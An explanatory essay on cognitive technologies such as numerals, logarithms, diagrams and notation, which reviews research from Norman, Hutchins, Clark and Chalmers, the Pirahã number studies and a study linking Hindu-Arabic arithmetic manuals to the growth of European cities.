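# Cognitive technologies and technological progress: how tools for thinking lead to further invention

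## What is a cognitive technology, and how does it differ from intelligence?

A cognitive technology is an invented and teachable aid to remembering, calculating, representing or reasoning. Examples include numerals, maps, ledgers, algebra and spreadsheets. A physical technology, such as a lathe or an engine, is an invented means of acting on matter or energy. The linguist Stephen Levinson (2023) makes nearly the same distinction between a culture's tools that amplify the body, such as hammers and jet planes, and those that amplify the mind, such as the abacus. The distinction applies better to uses than to objects, because some objects are both kinds of technology. A sextant, for example, is an optical instrument and also an aid to calculation.

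Intelligence is the general ability of a person or machine to learn, reason and solve new problems. A clever child who grows up without numerals still cannot do long division. People have long distinguished intelligence from what the Greeks called techne, a craft that one person can teach to another. The distinction matters for history because a society that solves problems its ancestors could not may have better minds, or much the same minds with better tools.

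### The main kinds, and when they appeared

Tally marks and writing record information. A shepherd who cuts a notch for each animal does not have to remember the count. Numerals and logarithms help people calculate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(ab) = log a + log b, so a person with a printed table can multiply two long numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm is the sum. Maps, graphs and coordinate systems are tools for representation. Coordinate systems identify each point by numbers, so shapes can be written as equations. People use ledgers to track who owes what to whom. In double-entry bookkeeping, the clerk records each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another.

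Algebra, proof and statistics help people reason. By following their rules, a person can reach conclusions or quantify uncertainty in ways that intuition would not have allowed. With software, a machine carries out the steps. These groups overlap considerably. For example, a ledger is also a record, and a spreadsheet is a ledger that does calculations automatically.

| Date | Cognitive technology | Main use |
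|---|---|---|
| from about 8000 BC | Clay tokens in Mesopotamia and its neighbours, one for each unit of goods | record |
| about 3300 BC | The earliest written tablets from Uruk, most of them accounts | record, keep account |
| about 2000 BC | Babylonian numerals with place value, in which a digit's worth depends on its position | calculate |
| about 300 BC | Euclid's *Elements*, geometry as a chain of proofs | reason |
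| 628 | Brahmagupta's rules for arithmetic with zero | calculate |
| about 820 | Al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra | reason |
| about 1300 | Double-entry ledgers of Italian merchants | keep account |
| 1614 | John Napier's logarithms | calculate |
| 1637 | René Descartes's geometry by equations | represent |
| 1654 | Letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat on probability | reason |
| 1786 | William Playfair's charts of trade figures | represent |
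| 1948 | The first program to run from a computer's own electronic memory, in Manchester | compute |
| 1979 | VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers | compute, keep account |

The earliest dates are rough, and archaeologists disagree about how soon people used the tokens for accounts at all.

### Norman's cognitive artifacts

Psychologists mostly use a related term, "cognitive artifact". Valeria Giardino's 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Donald Norman, who in 1991 applied it to artificial devices that "maintain, display, or operate upon information" and serve to represent something. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Things That Make Us Smart*, Norman wrote that the unaided mind is "highly overrated". People overcome its limits by making external representations, which are marks or objects outside the head that people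 use to do part of their thinking.

In Norman's most ordinary example, a man describes a car accident to friends, using two pencils for the cars and a paper clip for the dog. A friend can then pick up a pencil and suggest what the driver should have done instead. The pencils have the wrong weight and don't show speed. Norman thinks that leaving things out is both the strength and the danger of any representation, because people concentrate on what it includes and tend to forget the rest.

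The boundary of the category is less clear. In his 1999 encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, Edwin Hutchins describes Micronesian navigators who see the night sky as a compass of 32 points and steer between islands by it. Their scheme for reading the stars counts as a cognitive technology, even though it is not an object, because somebody worked it out and navigators teach it to their pupils. The same is true of mnemonics and memorized procedures. Spoken language is harder to place, because it is learned and shared but nobody set out to invent it. It does at least seem separable from thinking. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) review evidence that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other minds.

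### The person alone, the person with a tool, and the group

The phrase "what people can do" does not distinguish between what a person can do unaided, what the same person can do with a tool, and what a group can do with tools its members share.

Norman describes a game that shows the difference a tool makes. Two players take turns picking an unused digit from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Suppose A holds 8, 4 and 5, B holds 2 and 3, and it is B's turn. Most people have to work through the sums to choose a move. But the digits can also be arranged in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so the game becomes tic-tac-toe, and a person can easily see that B must take the 6 to stop A from completing the diagonal 4, 5, 6. The square helps the same player solve the same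 problem by changing only how it is represented. Norman adds that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer, so how good a representation is depends on the kind of reasoner using it.

Researchers have also measured how much such aids help. In the video game Tetris, players must fit falling shapes into gaps. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) reports David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's calculation that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with a button, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. The psychologist Ruth Day studied the prescription of an 81-year-old stroke patient who had to take six drugs at different hours. His doctor had listed them by drug. Day rearranged the list as a grid, with the drugs down the side and the times of day across the top.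 In her experiments, which Norman recounts, people interpreted the grid more accurately than the list.

Hutchins, following Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, thinks that a person who writes something down and reads it later uses writing and reading to do the job of memory, while the memory itself stays the same. On this view, the grid did not improve the patient's memory. If he is right, "amplify" is a loose word for what tools do, and achieving more with a tool is not evidence that a person's unaided ability has improved.

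For the group, the classic study is of a ship. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, observed and recorded the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy vessel that he calls the *Palau* (the name is a pseudonym). Near land the team, of up to ten people, has to establish the ship's position again and again, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the routine:

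1. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks through a device that shows each landmark's compass bearing.
2. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and reads them aloud.
3. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart with a protractor-like tool. The ship lies inside the small triangle where the three lines cross.
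4. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water.

The sailor at the sighting instrument has to find a landmark, read a number and report it on time, without needing to know where the ship is. More senior members of the team understand the whole procedure, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment, and the procedure as a whole produces the ship's position. Some of the work was done long before the voyage, when surveyors measured the coast and printed the results. *World Wide Weird*, an essay by Braden Allenby in Issues in Science and Technology, calls such charts and instruments "congealed cognition". *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about writing in general, which spares a society from having to solve the same problems again.

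Hutchins does not claim that groups always do better than individuals. They can do worse, and in his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication did not always help. His study closely describes one working practice. It is strong evidence about where the thinking takes place, but it provides no evidence about how much the tools add, because it had no comparison team without charts. The study does support Hutchins's warning that anyone who looks for the source of technology only inside individual heads will mistake a difference in technology between two societies for a difference in the quality of their minds. For example, the *Palau*'s crew had charts and a gyrocompass and the Micronesians had neither, but that does not mean the crew were more intelligent.

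### Is the tool part of the mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of the mind as well as an aid to it. They imagine Inga, who hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for Inga, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind.

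The argument does not apply to every book a person owns. Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether belief requires the last feature.

The best-known objection to the argument for the extended mind is that it confuses being connected to a thing with being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, point out that the nerves that drive a muscle are not part of the muscle, however closely they are linked. By the same reasoning, constantly using a notebook does not make it part of the mind. They propose that cognition involves states whose meaning, unlike that of ink on paper, does not come from social convention. But they concede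 that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against them.

The outcome of this debate matters little to the history of invention, because both sides can agree that Otto finds the museum with his notebook and gets lost without it.

### What remains when the tool is gone

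In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes tools by whether their users still benefit after the tools are taken away. He calls the abacus complementary because expert users can put it aside and calculate on an imagined one. He calls pocket calculators and satellite navigators competitive because they leave users with no comparable skill, so someone who loses the tool is no better at the task than before using it.

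John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, criticizes Krakauer's definitions as not very precise and suggests why an abacus differs from a calculator. The beads of an abacus show each step of a calculation, so users can learn to do the steps in their heads, while calculator users see only the keys and the answer. Hutchins is more pessimistic than Krakauer about tools like the calculator, because the skills they displace may atrophy and leave users worse off than before.

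Krakauer gives examples rather than data, and a tool's effect must depend largely on how people use it. A driver who studies the route on the screen may well learn their way around town. A competitive tool also isn't necessarily bad for invention. Probably few people who multiplied with logarithm tables memorized them, but this didn't harm astronomy as long as the tables remained available.

### The Flynn effect

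Test scores suggest that people's minds have changed as well as their tools. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that the average IQ of Americans had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. People comparing scores had missed the rise because publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test. In 1987 he reported gains of 5 to 25 points within a single generation in fourteen countries. People take these tests without notes or calculators, so the rise, now known as the Flynn effect, is in unaided performance.

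Genes cannot have changed fast enough to explain the rise in IQ scores. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores in Norway rose and later fell even between brothers in the same families, which suggests an environmental cause. Possible causes include better nutrition and smaller families. Flynn came to emphasize habits of thought. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a person with modern schooling gives the answer scored as correct, that both are mammals. American children gained a great deal on questions of this sort and very little in arithmetic or vocabulary, which fits Flynn's explanation.

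If Flynn is right, part of what IQ tests count as unaided ability comes from cognitive technologies, such as classification and hypothetical reasoning, that schools have taught until pupils no longer notice them. Learning a cognitive technology can even change the brain physically. Xie and Alanwar report that learning to read reorganizes the visual cortex. So the claim that minds stayed the same is plausible for the brain at birth but false for the trained adult. How far this applies to earlier centuries is unknown, because there are no IQ scores from them.

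### Two kinds of explosion

The difference between minds and tools also separates two ideas about runaway progress. One is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because machines design better machines. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvement.

In a technological explosion, the whole stock of physical and cognitive technologies grows at an accelerating rate, because existing tools make further tools easier to invent. The many who use and extend these technologies drive the growth.

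## How does a notation let the same mind solve harder problems?

A notation is a system of marks, such as numerals, algebra, sheet music or chemical formulas, with rules about which arrangements are valid and what they mean. Notations help people think in four main ways. People can write down intermediate results instead of remembering them. They can get correct results by following rules for rearranging the marks, without thinking about what the marks mean. Some notations replace a hard operation with an easy one. And a diagram can let a person see a conclusion that would otherwise take many steps to deduce. The multiplication 246 × 37 = 9,102 illustrates all four.

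### Multiplying on paper

With place value, the 4 in 246 means 40. To multiply by 37, a pupil multiplies by 7, then by 30, and adds the results:

```
    246
  ×  37
  -----
   1722
   7380
  -----
   9102
```

The pupil starts with 7 × 6 = 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Next, 7 × 4 = 28, plus the 4, makes 32, so the pupil writes a 2 and carries 3. Finally, 7 × 2 = 14, plus the 3, makes 17. For the second line the pupil writes a 0 and multiplies 246 by 3 in the same way. Someone doing this in their head has to remember 1,722 while working out 7,380. On paper, the pupil has to remember only one small product and one carried digit at a time.

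The pupil also doesn't have to think about how big the numbers are. One step of the second line multiplies 40 by 30, but the pupil only has to recall that 3 × 4 = 12 and write the digits in the right place. The whole calculation uses six single-digit products. Anyone who knows the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 can multiply numbers of any length this way, without knowing why the method works.

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilization advances as people increase the number of important operations they can perform without thinking. He therefore rejected the schoolbook advice to think about what one is doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. By taking over routine work, he wrote, a good notation frees the brain "to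 concentrate on more advanced problems". Whitehead assumes that people will use their freed attention this way, but a clerk who learns to multiply faster may just do more multiplication.

### The same multiplication on a counting board

Whitehead also wrote that multiplication was difficult before Arabic numerals. That is a little unfair to the Romans. CCXLVI × XXXVII looks hopeless on paper, but people who wrote Roman numerals mostly calculated on a counting board, where they moved pebbles or counters between columns for ones, tens, hundreds and thousands. Little evidence survives of exactly how the Romans multiplied, but the following method works. The user reads CCXLVI as two hundreds, four tens and six ones, multiplies each part by each part of XXXVII, and puts counters in the right columns. (Real boards also had places for fives, which this version leaves out.)

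| Step | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 30 | 6 | | | |
| 200 × 7 | | 14 | | |
| 40 × 30 | | 12 | | |
| 40 × 7 | | | 28 | |
| 6 × 30 | | | 18 | |
| 6 × 7 | | | | 42 |
| All counters | 6 | 26 | 46 | 42 |
| After exchanging tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the last step, the clerk exchanges every ten counters in a column for one in the next column up. Forty of the 42 ones become four tens, bringing the total to 50 tens, which become five hundreds. Thirty of the resulting 31 hundreds become three thousands. The clerk can write the answer as nine Ms followed by CII. The six products are the same as in the paper method, and the empty tens column serves the same purpose as the written 0.

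In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), Zhang and Norman tried to explain why Arabic numerals are so good for calculation. They built on their earlier paper, *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993), which compares eleven ways of representing numbers. For each system, they asked which physical feature shows the number of units and which shows the size of the unit. Egyptian scribes repeated a sign to show how many, but readers had to remember which sign meant a hundred. With Arabic numerals, readers can see the size of the unit from the digit's position but have to remember that the shape "4" means four. In the Greek alphabetic system, one letter meant 300, so readers had to separate the 3 from the hundred in their heads.

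Zhang and Norman divide multiplication into five steps. People do all five in their heads with Greek numerals, but do three of them on the page with Arabic numerals, because each digit's position is visible. Arabic numerals are also compact. Representing 447 takes 447 stones, fifteen Egyptian signs or eleven Roman ones (CCCCXXXXVII), but only three Arabic digits.

Zhang and Norman's classification puts the Roman counting board among the systems that use position, so Romans had place value on the board, though not in their written records. Zhang and Norman analyzed how the systems are built and did not measure how fast people calculate with them. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008), a later study using computer models, suggests that calculating directly with Roman numerals takes less mental work than with Arabic ones. To add CCXXXXVI and XXXVII, for example, a person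 can put all the symbols together and exchange them: seven Xs become LXX, and two Vs become another X, which gives CCLXXXIII. This method needs no addition table, but it requires handling many symbols.

Much of the gain from Arabic numerals came from recording and calculating in one medium. Moving the counters erases the previous step, while the paper method leaves the intermediate results, 1,722 and 7,380, on the page for someone else to check. This does not establish whether the numerals helped trade or cities grow.

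### Multiplying by adding

Logarithms avoid multiplication altogether. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents: 10^a × 10^b = 10^(a+b). With a table that gives logarithms to five decimal places, the calculation is:

- log 246 = 2.39094
- log 37 = 1.56820
- the sum is 3.95914

The user then looks for the number whose logarithm is 3.95914 and finds 9,102. A four-place table gives 3.9591, which leads to about 9,101, so users of logarithms give up some accuracy.

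Using logarithms isn't worth the trouble for small numbers. But multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper takes 64 single-digit products, while with logarithms it still takes two look-ups, one addition and one reverse look-up, provided the table is precise enough. Logarithms help even more with roots. To find a cube root, the user divides the number's logarithm by three and does a reverse look-up.

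Someone has to calculate a table of logarithms before others can use it. Napier worked on his logarithms for about twenty years. Henry Briggs, who developed the base-ten version, published the logarithms of 30,000 numbers to 14 decimal places in 1624.

### Seeing the answer in a diagram

A drawing of a rectangle 246 units long and 37 wide can show why the six products on the counting board are the right ones. Dividing the long side into 200, 40 and 6, and the short side into 30 and 7, makes six smaller rectangles whose areas are the six products. The drawing makes it obvious that they cover the whole rectangle without overlapping, which the written method doesn't show even though it gives the right answer.

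Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, tried to explain why diagrams help. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a person can infer everything in one from the other, and computationally equivalent only if the same inferences are also equally quick and easy in both. They then modelled how a problem solver would work from a list of sentences and from a diagram containing the same information. In the diagram model, the solver finds facts by location.

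Larkin and Simon compare two versions of a problem, one written as a list of sentences and the other drawn as a diagram. Two weights hang from a system of ropes and three pulleys, and the solver has to find the ratio between the weights when the system is in balance. Both versions use the same laws of physics and take seven steps to reach the answer, 5 to 1. With the sentences, the solver has to keep going back through the list to find which rope goes over which pulley, and Larkin and Simon count 138 items searched. With the diagram, the facts for each step are in the same place or next to each other, so the solver hardly has to search.

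Their second problem is a geometry proof. Two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, one cuts the other in half, and the task is to prove that the two triangles they form are congruent. The original statement includes nothing about the triangles' angles. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 items of information and had to add 78 more, such as points, segments and angles, before it could apply the rules of geometry. Those rules then added only ten. A person who draws the figure can see most of what the program had to work out.

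The size of this advantage depends on Larkin and Simon's assumption that seeing such things takes a person almost no effort. They built models of these problems and did not time people solving them. Nearly a decade later, in *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers (1996) still thought that researchers had no clear idea of how pictures help people understand or solve problems. Diagrams also don't help everyone. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw them may not have learned how to make inferences from them.

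### Number words and the imagined abacus

Experiments with people give more direct evidence, though mostly about simpler tools. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the experimenters began with one spool and added more, everyone used *hói* for one. When they began with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few".

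Before this naming test, the researchers had asked fourteen adults to put out the same number of balloons as there were spools:

| Task | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Spools in a visible line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| Spools in a visible line, at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| Spools hidden behind a folder after the participant had seen them | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup (nine participants) | 12 of 36 |

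In the three harder tasks, the Pirahã participants made larger errors with larger quantities, as they would if they were estimating. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand what an exact match is but have no good way to remember an exact quantity or transfer it from one place to another. On this account, number words help people do both, as written intermediate results do.

The result for the easiest task is in dispute. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon found that Pirahã speakers made errors even when they could pair the objects directly. Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's objects, AA batteries on an uneven surface, had rolled around. But in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013), Everett reports a repeat of the test that also used spools and balloons on a table. Fourteen other Pirahã adults got 32 of 56 trials right on the easiest task, and 24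 of 56 on both the right-angle and hidden tasks. Rolling batteries can't explain these errors, though Everett considers whether differences between villages might. It remains unclear whether people without number words can reliably match large sets they can see, but all three studies found that they have trouble when they need to remember the quantity.

In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) later found that English speakers, who do have number words, also fell back on estimates when a verbal task kept them from counting. This suggests that people need to be able to use number words at the time, not just to have learned them.

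Exact calculation doesn't always depend on words. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus. Their results suggest that the children hold the abacus in visual memory, with each column as a unit. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted the trained children's arithmetic less than that of people without the training. The study is better evidence of how these children calculate than of how much the training improved them, and researchers still disagree about whether it helps with other kinds of thinking.

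### Iverson's case for better notation

Kenneth Iverson, the computer scientist who designed the programming language APL, applied Whitehead's idea to computing. In his 1979 Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, he argued that mathematical notation helps people reason but is often ambiguous, while programming languages are precise and executable but worse for thinking. He wanted a notation that combined the strengths of both. It should make problems easy to express, suggest related ideas, hide unnecessary detail, be brief and make proofs easy.

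In APL, for example, +/ before a list adds up its numbers. Someone who knows this can guess that ×/ multiplies them. Iverson also used APL to prove the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. If the list 1, 2, ..., n is added pair by pair to the same list in reverse, each of the n pairs comes to n + 1, so the total is n(n + 1). This counts the list twice, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2. In APL each step is a short expression that a person can transform by rule and run on a computer. With n = 5, each expression should give 15.

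Iverson's evidence consists of examples like this, which show what a person can do with the notation. He did not compare APL users with people who used something else. APL needed special characters that ordinary keyboards lacked, and most programmers chose other languages. People choose notations for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that Iverson was wrong about how well APL supports thought.

### How notations catch on

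Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *How Notations Evolve*, compared the histories of notations in fields including music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming. They found 33 recurring patterns, which they group into three social stages:

1. **Invention and incubation.** Inventors usually adapt something familiar. Playfair based his charts on maps, but used the two directions for years and money.
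2. **Dispersion and divergence.** Other people take up the notation and change it. Richard Feynman meant his diagrams of particle interactions as a calculating aid for himself. Freeman Dyson refined the theory and published it first, and physicists in different places then developed their own versions.
3. **Institutionalization and sanctification.** Committees, textbooks, exams and software fix the notation, and people start to treat it as the only proper one.

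Mathematicians don't always adopt the best notation. Robert Recorde introduced the equals sign in 1557, but Descartes used a different symbol, and mathematicians tended to use whichever was common nearby. The historian Florian Cajori thought that = finally became standard because of Leibniz's prestige.

Zhang and colleagues also describe three stages in how people use a notation. People first use it to describe things, and later to generate ideas, as chemists do when they rearrange formulas on paper to predict reactions. This second stage matters most for invention, and it can also produce new notation. Once mathematicians had a standard way of writing sums with Σ, Gauss used the same pattern to write products with Π. Finally, people may come to judge the world by what the notation can express. Some musicologists, for example, have undervalued timbre and blue notes because sheet music can't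 capture them.

The study covers notations with established uses and well-documented histories, so its stages reasonably describe how successful notations develop. It can't show how many good notations disappeared early.

### The costs

Learning a notation takes a long time. Children spend years on written arithmetic, and even then the skill may not transfer to a new notation. Larkin and Simon point out that a person who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle to read either language in the other alphabet. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of people in the United States and Germany have low chart literacy. Changing an established notation is also slow. Users of SignWriting, a notation for sign languages, took more than four years to switch from writing signs from the observer's point of view to writing them from the signer's, because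 every existing textbook used the old one.

Symbols can also hide mistakes. If the pupil forgets the 0 in the second line of 246 × 37, the two lines become 1,722 and 738, and the answer is 2,460. This looks as plausible on the page as the correct answer, 9,102. A rough estimate, 250 × 40 = 10,000, shows that 2,460 must be wrong, but estimating means thinking about the size of the numbers, which the method lets people avoid.

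Algebraic notation can also hide a mistake. Suppose a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. Every line looks like ordinary algebra, but a − b is zero, so cancelling it means dividing by zero, which is not allowed. Diagrams can mislead too. Feynman diagrams look like pictures of particle tracks, and physics teachers have to keep warning students not to read them that way.

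An old complaint about notation is that people lose the skills it replaces. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories. He thinks writing will give them only reminders, and that people who read a lot without being taught will seem wise when they are not. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions.

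Thamus may have been right about memory, but remembering is only one part of thinking. Writing lets readers put two long arguments side by side, find where they contradict each other and come back to the problem years later, which is very hard to do from memory alone. This is a better reply to Thamus than the common one, made by Walter Ong in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), that Plato put his objection in writing. Ong's point shows that writing was useful to Plato, but not that Thamus was wrong about memory. For most purposes, the benefits of writing are probably worth some loss of memory. The loss matters more when people need the old skill to check the new tool, as when someone who has never learned to estimate accepts 2,460 as the answer to 246 × 37.

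## Did the spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals make European cities grow?

European cities where people wrote or printed arithmetic manuals with Hindu-Arabic numerals grew somewhat faster over the following century than similar cities without them. It is much less certain that the numerals caused the growth. *A Numerical Revolution* (Danna, Iori and Mina, 2022), a working paper that uses a catalogue of about 1,290 such manuals, argues that they did.

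### How the numerals reached merchants

Hindu-Arabic numerals, often called Arabic numerals, probably originated in India in the fifth century. In the twelfth century, scholars in Muslim Spain translated Arabic mathematical works into Latin, and European monks and university scholars began using the numerals for astronomy and calendar calculations.

Merchants learned the numerals by another route. Leonardo of Pisa, now known as Fibonacci, studied Arabic arithmetic in Bugia, a port in present-day Algeria, where his father was a customs official for the Pisan republic. In 1202 he completed the *Liber abaci*, a long Latin treatise that explained the numerals and applied them to commercial problems. Much of it was too advanced for a merchants' handbook. Nobody knows exactly when merchants started using the numerals, but Italian merchants were doing so by the end of the thirteenth century.

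Italian merchants had good reason to adopt Hindu-Arabic numerals. Almost every Italian city had its own coins, weights and measures, and the relative value of gold and silver kept changing. Merchants also began to use bills of exchange to pay abroad without shipping coins, and to profit from small differences in exchange rates. *Figuring Out* (Danna, 2021) translates a typical problem from a Florentine manual of about 1339. A mark of silver weighs 8 ounces in Avignon and costs 75 soldi there. In Genoa the same silver weighs 8¼ ounces. What price per mark must a merchant charge in Genoa to break even? The solution is to multiply 8 by 75 and divide the result, 600, by 8¼, which gives 72 soldi and 8 8/11 denari, with 12 denari to the soldo. Roman fractions were based on twelfths, so a clerk who used them had no standard way to write eight elevenths.

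### The abacus schools

Boys learned to solve such problems in abacus schools, usually over about two years between the ages of ten and thirteen. The name is misleading, because *abaco* meant any means of calculating. The teachers were laymen who taught in Italian, and many also worked as auditors or surveyors. They competed for pupils and challenged each other to solve difficult problems. Florence had more than 70 known teachers in over 20 schools. Smaller towns often paid for a school out of public funds, while schools in Florence and Venice relied on fees that small shopkeepers could afford.

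The manuals consist mostly of worked examples. Masters seem to have taught from them and passed them on to their successors. Historians estimate that a school had 25 to 50 pupils at a time, so more than a hundred pupils could learn from one manuscript in ten years.

### The slow move north

The numerals took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. The table gives the number of cities with at least one manual in the data that Danna and his co-authors analysed:

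| Century | Italy | Spain | Germany | France | Low Countries | England | All 13 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 14th | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 15th | 24 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 16th | 22 | 11 | 22 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 84 |

The skill mostly travelled with people. The first known master in northern Italy, who took up a public post in Verona in 1284, came from Florence. German merchants went to Venice for a business education and then supported schools at home. In sixteenth-century Antwerp, about half the masters on surviving lists had German names, and Protestants who fled Antwerp during the Dutch revolt took the skill to Amsterdam. The manuals therefore spread overland from one region to the next rather than along the sea routes that carried most goods.

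Italian merchants kept using the older Roman numerals and counting boards alongside Hindu-Arabic numerals, and Danna thinks they probably switched between them as convenient. As late as the 1780s, the Parisian watchmaker Jean-Antoine Lépine was among the first to use Arabic numerals consistently for the hours, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Re-counting the Cognitive History of Numerals*.

### Florence and Bruges

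Danna and colleagues argue that counting manuals is not just an indirect way of measuring trade, because manuals did not appear everywhere that trade was busy. They compare Florence with Bruges, which both had flourishing cloth industries and extensive trade networks in the fourteenth century. Florentine masters were producing many manuals at that time, but the first known manual from Bruges dates from 1569. Lübeck, a leading port of the Hanseatic League of northern trading cities, had none until 1547, and Bremen had none before 1600.

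This is good evidence that the manuals track a particular skill. It also suggests that a city could do well without many local people with that skill. Florentines dominated international finance in fourteenth-century Bruges, so the city could use their calculations without teaching its own merchants to calculate. The comparison is also between regions, so it doesn't rule out that the busiest cities within Italy or Germany were the first to hire teachers.

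### What the study measured

The catalogue contains about 350 manuscripts and 940 printed editions from the late thirteenth century to 1600. Danna and colleagues had population figures for 815 cities, and 1,054 of the manuals came from 97 of these. They used population as a proxy for economic growth because there are no figures for income per person in cities of this period.

The study compared each city's number of manuals in one century with its change in population over the next. The delay allows time for pupils to grow up and for the skill to spread among local merchants. There were 1,838 observations, each for one city in one century. The first comparison adjusted for the city's population at the start of the century and for whether it had a printing press, a university, a state government, a Roman road, a navigable river or a seaport.

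They made three further comparisons. The first compares each city with itself in other centuries, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a good harbour. The second adds an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a city had manuals but should have no other connection with its growth. The third pairs the 97 cities that had manuals with 97 similar cities that did not.

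| Comparison | Growth with 10% more manuals | Growth with at least one manual |
|---|---|---|
| Between cities | 1.12% higher | 15.3% higher |
| Each city with itself | 0.61% higher | no statistically significant difference |
| Each city with itself, using the instrumental variable | 3.8% higher | 107% higher |
| Matched cities | 0.76% higher | 11% higher |

"Growth" here is the population at the end of the century divided by the population at the start. If a city of 10,000 would otherwise have grown to 12,000, growth that is 1.12% higher would bring it to about 12,130.

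Three of the four estimates for additional manuals are small, and the estimate that compares each city with itself is only weakly significant, because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Few cities had any manuals, so only 131 of the 1,838 observations include one.

Without any adjustments, the correlation between manuals and later growth is close to zero. Large cities had more manuals but tended to grow more slowly, so a real benefit could be hidden until one adjusts for size. The study's result therefore depends on making that adjustment correctly. Medieval population figures are rough, and if the figure for the start of a century is too low, the city will seem both smaller and faster-growing than it was.

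### Can distance settle the question of cause?

Danna and colleagues' instrumental variable was a city's distance from the first place in its country to produce a manual, such as Regensburg in Germany or Lyon in France. If the country had no manual yet, they used the distance to the nearest place abroad that was already a centre for manuals. The first manual in a country was usually also the first in its language, so the skill spread from there. Cities closer to these centres had more manuals.

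The method isolates the effect of manuals only if distance from the centre affected growth through them alone. Danna and colleagues point out that the growth of German cities in the fifteenth century was unrelated to their distance from Regensburg. The assumption is harder to accept for London or Lisbon. When the first English manuals appeared in London in the sixteenth century, the measured distance fell for towns all over England. If English towns then grew for some other reason, such as Atlantic trade, the method could wrongly attribute that growth to the manuals. The calculation accounts for differences between cities and between centuries, but not for one country growing unusually fast in a particular century.

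The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. It implies that a city with at least one manual ended the next century with about twice the population it would otherwise have had. The estimated effect of additional manuals is about six times the ordinary estimate, which compares each city with itself over time. Danna and colleagues think the ordinary estimates are too low because many manuals are lost and the surviving ones understate how widely merchants used the numerals. Lost manuscripts are a problem, especially outside Italy, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

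The comparison of matched cities gives a more believable figure. Danna and colleagues matched cities on country, geography, average population, and whether they had a university or a state government. They could not match on traits missing from the records, such as how ambitious the local merchants were.

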